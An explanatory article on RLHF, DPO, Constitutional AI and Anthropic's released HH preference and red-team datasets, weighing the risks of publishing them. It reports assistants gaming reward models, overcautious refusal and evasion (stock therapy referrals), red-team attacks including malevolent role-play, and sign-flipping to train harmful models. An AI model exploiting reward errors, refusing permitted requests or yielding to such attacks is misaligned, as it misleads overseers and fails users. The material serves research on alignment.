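# Published assistant-alignment papers and preference datasets, and their use by other AI developers

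## How preference data and a published recipe turn a language model into an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through two kinds of training. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text gives them knowledge and the ability to write fluently. Post-training then uses examples and judgements of how an assistant should answer. Preference data record those judgements by pairing two answers to the same request and marking which one the judge preferred.

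In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published detailed papers on post-training and released the HH (helpful and harmless) dataset of human comparisons it had trained on. Other developers later used the data, the methods or just the vocabulary. Publishing this work helps safety researchers check and extend it, but it also helps anyone who wants to build a capable assistant. Weighing these effects requires some knowledge of what the data do and how hard they are to use.

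### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert explains that software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The model produces a whole response by repeating this step.

Pretraining does not ensure that a language model will answer a question. Asked for the capital of France, a model that has only been pretrained may well respond with another quiz question, because the web has many lists of quiz questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, attributes this problem to the training objective, since predicting the text of web pages is a different goal from helping a user safely.

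Their remedy began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. Lambert explains that this stage mostly teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

Somebody has to write the good answers, and writing answers is much harder than judging them, for both people and models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this difference as a core reason why preference data work so well.

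### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is two model responses to the same conversation, one of which a judge marked as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its pairs through a chat window. Crowdworkers talked to a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. OpenAI's contractors instead ranked between four and nine responses at once, which is efficient because a ranking of four contains six pairs and one of nine contains 36.

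"Chosen" means only that a judge preferred a response to the other one in its pair, and both may be right or both wrong. Judges also often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Any single label is therefore noisy, and the method depends on many thousands of comparisons.

A reward model turns the votes into a score. Developers usually take a language model, remove the last layer, which would predict tokens, and put in one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. (Anthropic's papers call the result a preference model.) Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for converting pairwise comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ is the logistic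 function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted preference for the chosen response is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the scores were reversed, the predicted preference would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training would push harder to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it, and a score means little except in comparison with that of another response to the same prompt.

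### Reinforcement learning and its leash

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes a response to a prompt, a reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic both used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm. People no longer rate the responses at this stage, and OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for it had no human labels.

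The objective has two parts:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training pairs. An assistant optimized hard enough for a high score will produce text that the reward model overrates, or give one stock answer to everything. Bai and colleagues saw something similar earlier in their project, when many of their models recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. They blamed too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

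Bai and colleagues also measured this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained assistants against one reward model and checked the scores with the other. The two roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit the training model's errors. Even so, they set the penalty for drifting from the original language model very low, at 0.001, and thought it might be unnecessary. The penalty is standard, but how much it affects training varies between laboratories.

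OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At Anthropic, the same training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of larger models. It also made models already trained on code better at programming. Capability gains that are a by-product of safety research are called capabilities externalities.

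### Why DPO put preference data within reach of small groups

RLHF is awkward to run because it involves training several models, one of which generates new text throughout, and it can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above, which has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling factor in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

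r(x, y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

This is the reward-model loss with a new definition of the score. A response's score now depends on how much more likely the model is to produce it than the starting model was. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both responses score zero and the predicted preference is 0.5. Training then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

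The DPO loss takes about four lines of code, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 6*. He recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. For example, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available assistant that had been trained with PPO on the HH dataset, and could find no prompt or setting at which it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, their own DPO model, trained on the same dataset, improved even on the responses that Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen. In a test on summarizing forum posts, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and PPO won about 57%.

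Those models had at most six billion parameters, and by Lambert's account it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to work out the right data and settings for DPO. The loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so the chosen one can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Lambert judged in 2026 that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still credits it with being much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

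DPO's solid results were good enough for a university group in 2023. DPO solves the same problem as RLHF with the same data, but it takes less computing and far less engineering, so the main thing these groups still needed was the data. Most could not afford to buy it, since Lambert's textbook gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor. DPO therefore made a free set of human preference pairs more valuable.

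### AI feedback and distillation

AI feedback means preference judgements made by a model instead of people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method of the same name, which uses AI feedback. In this method, a model critiques, revises and compares responses using a written list of principles. Lambert's *Lecture 7* puts the cost of one human preference at $1 to $10 or more, and one AI preference at less than a cent.

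Distillation now means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer needs only access to the stronger model's answers to do this, which is why distillation became openly disputed in 2026. In an older technical sense, distillation means training a smaller model to match a larger one's full set of probabilities.

### How know-how leaves a laboratory

Laboratories can acquire know-how from one another through data, written recipes, concepts and vocabulary, code, staff who change jobs, and model outputs. A single project often draws on several of these.

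Preference data are the easiest to reuse directly, because a file of preference pairs can go straight into a training run. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues mixed their own comparisons with summarization data that OpenAI researchers had released, and said they hoped such releases would become standard practice. Downloaded pairs are less effective, however. Lambert's textbook stresses that preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, and a public dataset contains responses from someone else's model.

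Written recipes include papers, settings and the instructions labellers follow. OpenAI published the full labelling instructions for InstructGPT. The document later disappeared from public view, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that he recovered a copy, which he now hosts. Alongside *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic posted many of its prompts and principles in a public repository, so anyone with a capable enough model could try the method without any of Anthropic's harmlessness labels.

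Vocabulary spreads between developers faster than anything else, but it is the weakest evidence of influence. The InstructGPT paper, from Anthropic's direct competitor OpenAI, took the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" from a 2021 Anthropic paper by Askell and colleagues and credited it. Bibliographies seldom show what researchers carry from one employer to the next, but a footnote in the same paper records that Amanda Askell contributed while at OpenAI and had since joined Anthropic.

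The reuse of code is easier to trace. The DPO experiments, for example, used CarperAI's open-source RLHF toolkit, trlX, and a fine-tuned model that the group had posted online. Many such projects build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the training data are public. Even when a laboratory publishes nothing, other developers can acquire its know-how through distillation, which means training their own models on its assistant's answers.

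### Three grades of evidence

Most of these routes leave only partial traces, so a claim that one developer "used" another's release should be graded by the strength of its evidence. The strongest evidence is a developer's own statement that it trained on the data, as Rafailov and colleagues state for the HH dataset. A statement that it followed the method is weaker but still informative. For example, Bai, Jones and colleagues wrote that their reinforcement learning followed the approach of Stiennon and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the summarization data.

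A citation alone is the weakest evidence of influence of the three, because a citation count includes papers cited mainly for contrast. The same Anthropic paper discusses LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, at some length, mostly to point out differences. LaMDA's developers collected absolute ratings, while Anthropic collected comparisons, and they did not use reinforcement learning.

The middle grade is especially uncertain because the published methods share a source. The InstructGPT paper also followed Stiennon and colleagues, so resemblance alone cannot show whether a later assistant with a reward model and PPO owes its design to OpenAI, to Anthropic or to the earlier work both built on.

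If a company never mentions the HH dataset, it is hard to tell whether the company ignored it, tested and discarded it, or trained on it. Commercial RLHF is mostly closed, and Lambert notes that vendors' contracts often restrict the release of preference data. According to his textbook, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

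Even a developer's explicit statement that it trained on the data doesn't show how much difference the publication made. OpenAI's paper came out in March 2022 and Anthropic's in April, so a developer who wanted the general recipe that spring could have gotten most of it from either.

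## What Anthropic published between December 2021 and December 2022

### What OpenAI had already made public

Much of the method was public before Anthropic wrote about it. In 2019 OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. According to Bai and colleagues, a bug in one run flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write natural-sounding text with the most negative sentiment possible. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to write summaries and released the comparisons they used. Each comparison contains two summaries of the same text and a trained worker's judgement of which is better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used about 93,000 of these comparisons. It was the first of four papers on assistants that Anthropic published in just over a year.

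OpenAI's InstructGPT paper followed in March 2022. It described the full training sequence, from supervised fine-tuning to PPO, but OpenAI did not release most of the comparison data. Readers had a method for training an assistant, but the public comparisons were of summaries. According to Bai and colleagues, InstructGPT also had no training for harmlessness, and its reward models had at most six billion parameters.

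### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They expect a helpful assistant to attempt the task, ask for details it needs, and redirect a badly conceived request, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information with the right amount of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

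Anthropic's researchers chose these words because they are simple and memorable, but admitted that they are also ambiguous. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user wants help with something that would hurt other people. The researchers expected the best behaviour in such cases to be a compromise, but their definition has no rule for reaching one. The problem recurs in the next three papers.

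The first experiment used a prompt instead of training. Two staff members wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and an ideal assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and the researchers put them before every request. The assistant never refused anything in these conversations. To measure the prompt's effect, staff wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer a model favoured. The prompt raised scores even on questions about harmlessness, which the conversations never covered. It made small models worse at writing code, apparently by confusing them, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at it.

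Anthropic posted the prompt and its instructions to contractors online, and contributed the test questions to BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. These small releases came before any of the preference data.

A long prompt takes up context space and computation every time the model answers. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect from prompting, which the paper illustrates with counting. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on the same sequence makes it predict counting sequences with high confidence, but doesn't make it predict that a new text will open with 64.

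Askell and colleagues' alternative, context distillation, trains a model to behave as it would with the prompt in front of it. The loss is

loss = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. In practice, the researchers ran text through their 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt in front. Half of it was ordinary pretraining text and half was questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. At each position they stored the model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without seeing the prompt. This is distillation in the older technical sense, with a prompted model as the teacher. Contractors could tell the two versions apart, but only just, and preferred the one with the full prompt about 53% of the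 time.

### Pretraining a reward model on public votes

Askell and colleagues also tested when training a model on comparisons between answers works better than training it to imitate good ones. Models trained on comparisons were much better at picking out the better answer when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. The two methods did about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails them. The quality of an assistant's replies is mostly a matter of degree, so this result was a reason to collect comparisons.

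Because human comparisons are expensive, Anthropic's researchers added a stage they called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on the human data. In this stage, a reward model learns from judgements people had already made in public. The largest source was StackExchange, with 5.8 million training pairs. The researchers scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added one if the asker accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. For example, an accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 3 + 1 = 4 and an unaccepted one with one upvote scores 1, so the first counts as better. Reddit comments supplied another 1.1 million pairs, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism supplied 1.4 million.

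Surprisingly, pretraining worked better when the researchers discarded the ranking. They split each pair, made up of a better answer A and a worse answer B, into two exercises. The model learned to prefer the label "good" to "bad" on A in one, and "bad" to "good" on B in the other. With 500 pairs of data for the final task, this version was about five percentage points more accurate than pretraining on the ranked pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it was about two points more accurate.

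Anthropic's explanation is that a firm ranking learned in pretraining hinders the model if the final task ranks things differently, because the model has to unlearn it. Its researchers tested this on 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order. Models that first learned a badly scrambled version of the order ended up worse than models with no such pretraining.

The extra stage mostly helped models with more than about a billion parameters. It was unusually easy for other groups to copy because the votes were public and the scoring rule can be stated in two sentences.

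### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues described the much larger effort behind the HH dataset. Crowdworkers typically made about four comparisons per conversation. Around 80% of the data came from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Roughly 20 workers produced most of the early data.

Anthropic checked how well its workers wrote but did not filter them by label quality. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful". It didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

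Anthropic collected the helpfulness comparisons in three tranches, almost entirely with 52-billion-parameter models. For the base tranche, workers talked to the context-distilled model. For the second, the model usually wrote 16 candidate replies and a reward model trained on the base tranche picked the best, a method called best-of-16 or rejection sampling. The last tranche, which Anthropic calls "online", came from assistants already trained with RLHF. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly once a week on all the data so far, then had workers talk to the new assistants.

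Collecting data online kept the reward model's training pairs close to the replies it had to score, but better replies are harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of test pairs from the base tranche, 70% from the best-of-16 tranche and 67% from the online tranche. To check that the newer data were better and not just more plentiful, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the base tranche and the other an even mixture of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Adding more data of the same kind helped less. By the paper's fitted formula, doubling the number of helpfulness comparisons raises a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The published files are a snapshot of this process, and anyone who later downloaded them would have had to hire workers to continue it.

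For harmlessness, Anthropic instead asked workers to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. In training, the reply they picked counted as the worse one. This let workers keep pushing a model towards worse behaviour, but the data contained few examples of good answers to harmful requests. An assistant can score very well on such data by flatly refusing.

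Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They called such an assistant a "hostage negotiator" and concluded that their data made this behavior very hard to learn. They partly compensated by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to have workers pick the better reply instead.

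Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in the reward models. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds largely solved this, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact mixture.

### What the training did to the models

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did no supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. Reinforcement learning began from the context-distilled model and used about 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written in the same style.

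Bai and colleagues found a surprisingly simple pattern in these runs. For much of training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line with the square root of the KL divergence between the assistant π and its starting point π₀:

gain in reward ∝ √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence. The researchers explain this by considering a small change, of size δ, in the model's probabilities. The starting model has had no training on this reward, so a small change should generally move the reward in proportion to δ. KL divergence is zero when the starting and changed models are identical and is never negative, so near that point it grows in proportion to δ². The reward should then grow with the square root of the divergence. The researchers suggested that this could help predict how far a model has to move to reach a given reward, and perhaps how well a large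 model would perform after training, based on runs with a small one.

When crowdworkers compared versions of the assistant from different points in training, the later ones did better, but by less than their higher scores from the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the workers' live conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate those scores.

RLHF lowers small models' scores on standard tests, an effect known as an alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which even these larger models did not improve. A group that could train only small models would have concluded that RLHF makes models worse.

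The gain in programming was modest and limited to large models. Prompting the original code model with a few sample conversations improved it slightly more, which suggests that RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to use. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 56% of the time, though the researchers warned that many of the writers' prompts were easy.

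### What a record looks like, and how many there are

The published pairs have a very simple format. As Anthropic explains in the README, the introductory note in its repository, each line of a file holds two texts, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Both contain the same conversation up to the last reply, where they differ. Anthropic's instructions to its workers include a harmless example that shows what this would look like:

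| Field | Conversation so far | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| chosen | A cat owner who has just gotten a dog asks how to introduce them | Introduce them slowly, give each a safe place to retreat to, and see a professional if there are serious problems |
| rejected | The same question | 70% of such households have trouble, but feeding the animals side by side always works |

The rejected reply is wrong about the feeding, and its statistic is made up. A reward model would have to learn this from the label alone, because the records don't include the reason for each choice. They also omit how strongly the worker preferred one reply. Anthropic's chat window collected that information, but Anthropic used it only to drop comparisons in which the worker had barely any preference.

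Bai and colleagues give these approximate numbers of comparisons:

| Tranche | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Later papers often give slightly different figures. A count of about 44,000 helpful pairs covers only the base tranche. Others report about 122,000 helpful pairs in all, 4,000 more than the table, probably because they include the test set. Anthropic's standard split put 95% of the data into training and 5% into testing. If the 162,000 comparisons in the table were the whole dataset, the test set would have about 8,100 rows. If they are only the training pairs, it would have about 8,500, which is much closer to the 8,552 rows that Baselight, a catalogue of datasets, lists in the test file of one public copy. Adding the test pairs brings the helpful total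 to around 124,000, and removing some duplicates or faulty records could easily reduce that to 122,000.

The number of harmlessness comparisons varies between 42,000 and 44,000 for a similar reason. The paper includes 2,000 comparisons from best-of-16 sampling, but according to the README, the public harmlessness pairs come only from the base models. The 44,000 reported in a later paper probably includes the 42,000 base pairs and roughly 2,000 test pairs.

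These figures are all counts of comparisons. The dataset has about four comparisons per conversation, so it covers only around 40,000 conversations. Comparisons from the same conversation share much of their text.

### The red-team transcripts

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., August 2022) published 38,961 such attacks by 324 crowdworkers, who tried to get an assistant to say harmful things, usually over one to four turns, and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. They attacked models of three sizes and four kinds: a nearly plain language model, one with the 14-conversation prompt, one that wrote 16 replies and showed the two least harmful, and one trained with RLHF.

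The best-of-16 assistants were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers. Larger RLHF assistants were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other three kinds showed no such trend. The evidence for the RLHF trend is limited because the harmlessness scores came from the same reward model used to train those assistants, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

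The 14-conversation prompt made little difference, though it had looked effective in Askell and colleagues' tests the year before. Ganguli and colleagues suggest this may be because fixed test questions are easier to withstand than a person who keeps trying.

They also found that people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Reducing the rating to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

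Each transcript comes with much more information than a preference pair:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| transcript | The full conversation |
| min_harmlessness_score_transcript | The reward model's score for the assistant's most harmful reply |
| num_params, model_type | The size and kind of model |
| rating | The attacker's own rating of success |
| task_description | The attacker's short summary of the plan |
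| task_description_harmlessness_score | The reward model's score for that summary |
| red_team_member_id | An arbitrary number for the attacker |
| is_upworker | Whether the attacker came from Upwork |
| tags | Up to six topic labels, for a random sample of 1,000 attacks |

The transcripts share a repository with the HH dataset, but they contain only the conversation as it happened, without the replies workers didn't choose, so they are not preference pairs. They are suited to studying attacks or building harm classifiers. The two sets have a common origin. Workers made about 17,700 of the attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic trained its harmlessness reward model on the comparisons they made during those attacks.

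The transcripts are also incomplete. Anthropic's staff had found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the public set does not include this kind of attack. A filter removed conversations that seemed to contain personal details such as addresses or social security numbers, many of which the models may have invented.

### Constitutional AI

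In December 2022, Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. It has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

The supervised stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will answer many requests that it should refuse. For example, it might explain how to read a partner's private messages. The researchers then ask the model to criticize its answer according to one of the constitution's principles, such as one about avoiding harm to others. The criticism might be that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy. Next, they ask the model to rewrite the answer to address this criticism, and the new version might decline and suggest talking to the partner instead. Supervised fine-tuning on many revised answers produces an assistant that gives this kind of reply straight away.

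In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned assistant writes two replies to each of a large set of harmful prompts. A model picks the reply that better follows the principles, which creates a preference pair without a human judge. The researchers mix these pairs with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a single reward model on the mixture, and use it for reinforcement learning in the usual way. The supervised stage gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, since the assistant's replies are already close to what the researchers want, and reinforcement learning then improves them significantly.

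The resulting assistant tended to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of avoiding the subject, which is close to the "hostage negotiator" that the April data could not produce. The method still needed crowdworkers' comparisons to train helpfulness, so a group that couldn't afford to collect them would have needed a public source such as the HH dataset.

### What Anthropic kept back, and the terms on the rest

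Anthropic released no weights for its assistants or reward models in 2022, and the repository contains the data but not the training code. Ganguli and colleagues say they did not release the harmlessness classifier, the reward model that scored the transcripts. They did publish its scores, so other researchers could have trained a rough imitation.

A company with its own large language model could have reconstructed most of the method from these papers. Askell and colleagues list the dimensions of seven models, the largest with 64 layers, and the approximate make-up of the 400 billion tokens of training text. The April 2022 paper gives the main PPO settings, including the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

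Anthropic released the helpfulness pairs with the April paper and said in the paper that the harmlessness pairs would follow. It added those to the same repository, but neither the papers nor the README gives the date. In August, it released the red-team transcripts, which cover conversations from November 2021 to June 2022.

The Government of India's public catalogue of AI datasets lists Anthropic HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Baselight lists a copy under CC0, which places a work in the public domain. That copy came from a user of the data-sharing site Kaggle, so its label is weak evidence of Anthropic's own terms.

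In the README, Anthropic describes the data as intended for research, especially research that can make models less harmful, and warns that some of the content may be upsetting. The MIT licence permits other uses, so keeping to research is voluntary. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, also warns against using the pairs for supervised training of dialogue agents, because doing so is likely to produce harmful models. Because of how Anthropic collected the harmlessness pairs, even the chosen reply may be one that no assistant should give.

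## The case for release, and the risks Anthropic named in 2022

### Why share the data at all

OpenAI published its InstructGPT method but kept most of the comparison data private. Bai and colleagues explained why they released their data in "Alignment Data as a Public Good", a short section of their April 2022 paper. They use "alignment data" to mean examples that teach a model how to behave, such as preference pairs. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for anyone else, such as a file on a public website.

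Bai and colleagues released their data mainly so that other people could check results. They expected mistakes to have worse consequences as AI systems became more powerful and widespread. They thought the only convincing way to deal with safety failures in advanced systems was to build a community of experts who could test those systems for themselves. That would stay "almost impossible" while each organization kept its alignment knowledge to itself, and sharing data seemed the easiest way to let others validate results. They complained that alignment researchers did not usually share data, and pointed to "some recent work" without saying whose.

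This is an argument for releasing more than Anthropic did. With the pairs, an outside group could train a reward model and check whether it predicted the workers' choices as well as the paper reported. The group could not test the assistants, because Anthropic did not release the weights. It also could not learn much by training a small assistant of its own, since RLHF affects small models differently.

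They expected some companies to object that publishing their comparisons would harm the privacy of the users who supplied them. They proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and sharing it openly. Anthropic could do this because it had paid crowdworkers for its comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues had also told the people who attacked the models that Anthropic might publish their conversations without their names.

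Bai and colleagues also worried about "commercial moats", meaning advantages that protect a company from its competitors. If a company's safety method helps it win customers, the company has a reason to keep the method secret, which may leave other companies' models less safe.

The last part of the argument is about who decides how an assistant should behave. The crowdworkers' common sense was enough to test whether the training worked, but the authors didn't think researchers alone should decide what people can expect from AI systems in use. Outsiders had found it hard to contribute because nobody had specified what kind of data a developer needed. By 2022, several projects had used human comparisons successfully, which gave outsiders a format they could work with.

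Bai and colleagues therefore suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a very good dataset of comparisons, under governance that gave more of society a say. Developers could use the dataset for training and testing, and it might begin to set standards. In 2022, private companies, including Anthropic, made these decisions out of public view, and people with a financial interest held the power. Bai and colleagues called their proposal speculative and did not say who would pay for it.

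### "No such argument"

Bai and colleagues agreed that people could use language models for harm, but wrote in the same section that "no such argument can be made for alignment data".

The rest of the paper makes this claim hard to accept. Two pages earlier, it says that its training methods "enhance the capabilities of large models" and describes aligned behaviour as "just another capability". Just after the claim, it warns that preference modelling and RLHF could serve censorship, fraud and misinformation. It also raises concerns about ordinary commercial products, especially if developers train them to hold users' attention or to persuade. It adds that anyone who can optimize a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and get a harmful one, since a reward model that recognizes harmless answers also recognizes harmful ones. As a footnote in the paper mentions, a sign error in OpenAI's GPT-2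 experiment had already done something like this by accident.

Flipping the sign on purpose requires bad intent, but a developer could create another risk without it. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained only to be helpful were much easier to use for harmful ends. The helpfulness comparisons came out first, so for a while anyone who trained on the public comparisons alone was training the kind of assistant the paper warned about, a risk that the argument for release does not mention.

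A narrower defence of release holds up better. A language model can answer a dangerous request, whereas a file of comparisons does nothing until somebody uses it to train a capable model. The paper's warnings are also mostly about techniques, which other papers had already described. But this defence depends on capable models being hard to get, so it weakened as companies released better open-weight models. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

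### The August list of pros and cons

Four months later, Anthropic researchers, many of whom had also worked on the April paper, made the kind of argument that paper had ruled out. In an appendix on the red-team transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues list reasons for and against publishing them, and the first reason against is that people could use the data to train harmful agents. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the transcripts are not preference pairs. But the harmlessness pairs came from the same sort of conversation, and it is difficult to see why the warning would apply only to the transcripts.

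Anthropic's first reason for releasing the data was that a norm of openly sharing red-teaming findings could help the field find and fix safety failures faster. Researchers could also use the transcripts to automate red-team attacks. The Bot Adversarial Dialogues dataset, which contains about 5,000 conversations with much smaller models, was a precedent, and other researchers seemed to find it useful.

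The most concrete reason for release was the cost of collecting the data. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000, and that engineers' time and computing made the total at least ten times higher. That is at least $600,000 for 38,961 attacks, or about $15 each, including about $1.50 for the worker. The reported Mechanical Turk rates, $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, give a similar figure for the worker's pay. The researchers therefore called the release a public good, in keeping with Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

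The list includes four other drawbacks. Journalists or critics might pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press. The material could upset readers. The filter for personal details might have missed some, and the transcripts might reveal weaknesses in systems that companies had already deployed.

Ganguli and colleagues reviewed a sample of the data and decided that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the harms. They also consulted academic experts and one representative from each of three companies deploying language models, and those consulted generally agreed. Still, the researchers felt that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum. They wrote in the documentation that nobody should use the data to make models more harmful.

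It is unclear how much the transcripts added to the danger. Ganguli and colleagues cite GPT-4chan to show how easily someone can build a harmful model from public data. An independent researcher trained that model in June 2022 on posts from a notoriously racist message board. The example also suggests that a person who only wanted a model to produce abuse did not need Anthropic's transcripts. Some attacks asked for more dangerous information, such as instructions for a bomb, and the researchers admitted that they did not know whether their workers had the expertise to judge those answers.

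Later research has confirmed the general risk. Even a limited amount of harmful training data can weaken a model's safety training, and both *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) propose defences against this.

### The risk that the papers barely discuss

The risks above all involve misuse, in which someone wants a harmful system or harmful text. Publication can also help a rival company build a useful assistant sooner or more cheaply. The rival means no harm, but this may still be bad for safety if competition leads companies to build powerful systems before they know how to control them.

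These risks come from different parts of the release. The harmful text is in the transcripts and the harmlessness pairs. A company building a product would have got more from the written recipe and the helpfulness comparisons, which are mostly innocuous. Anthropic's precautions, such as filtering out personal details and withholding the harm classifier, therefore did very little to prevent the release from helping rivals.

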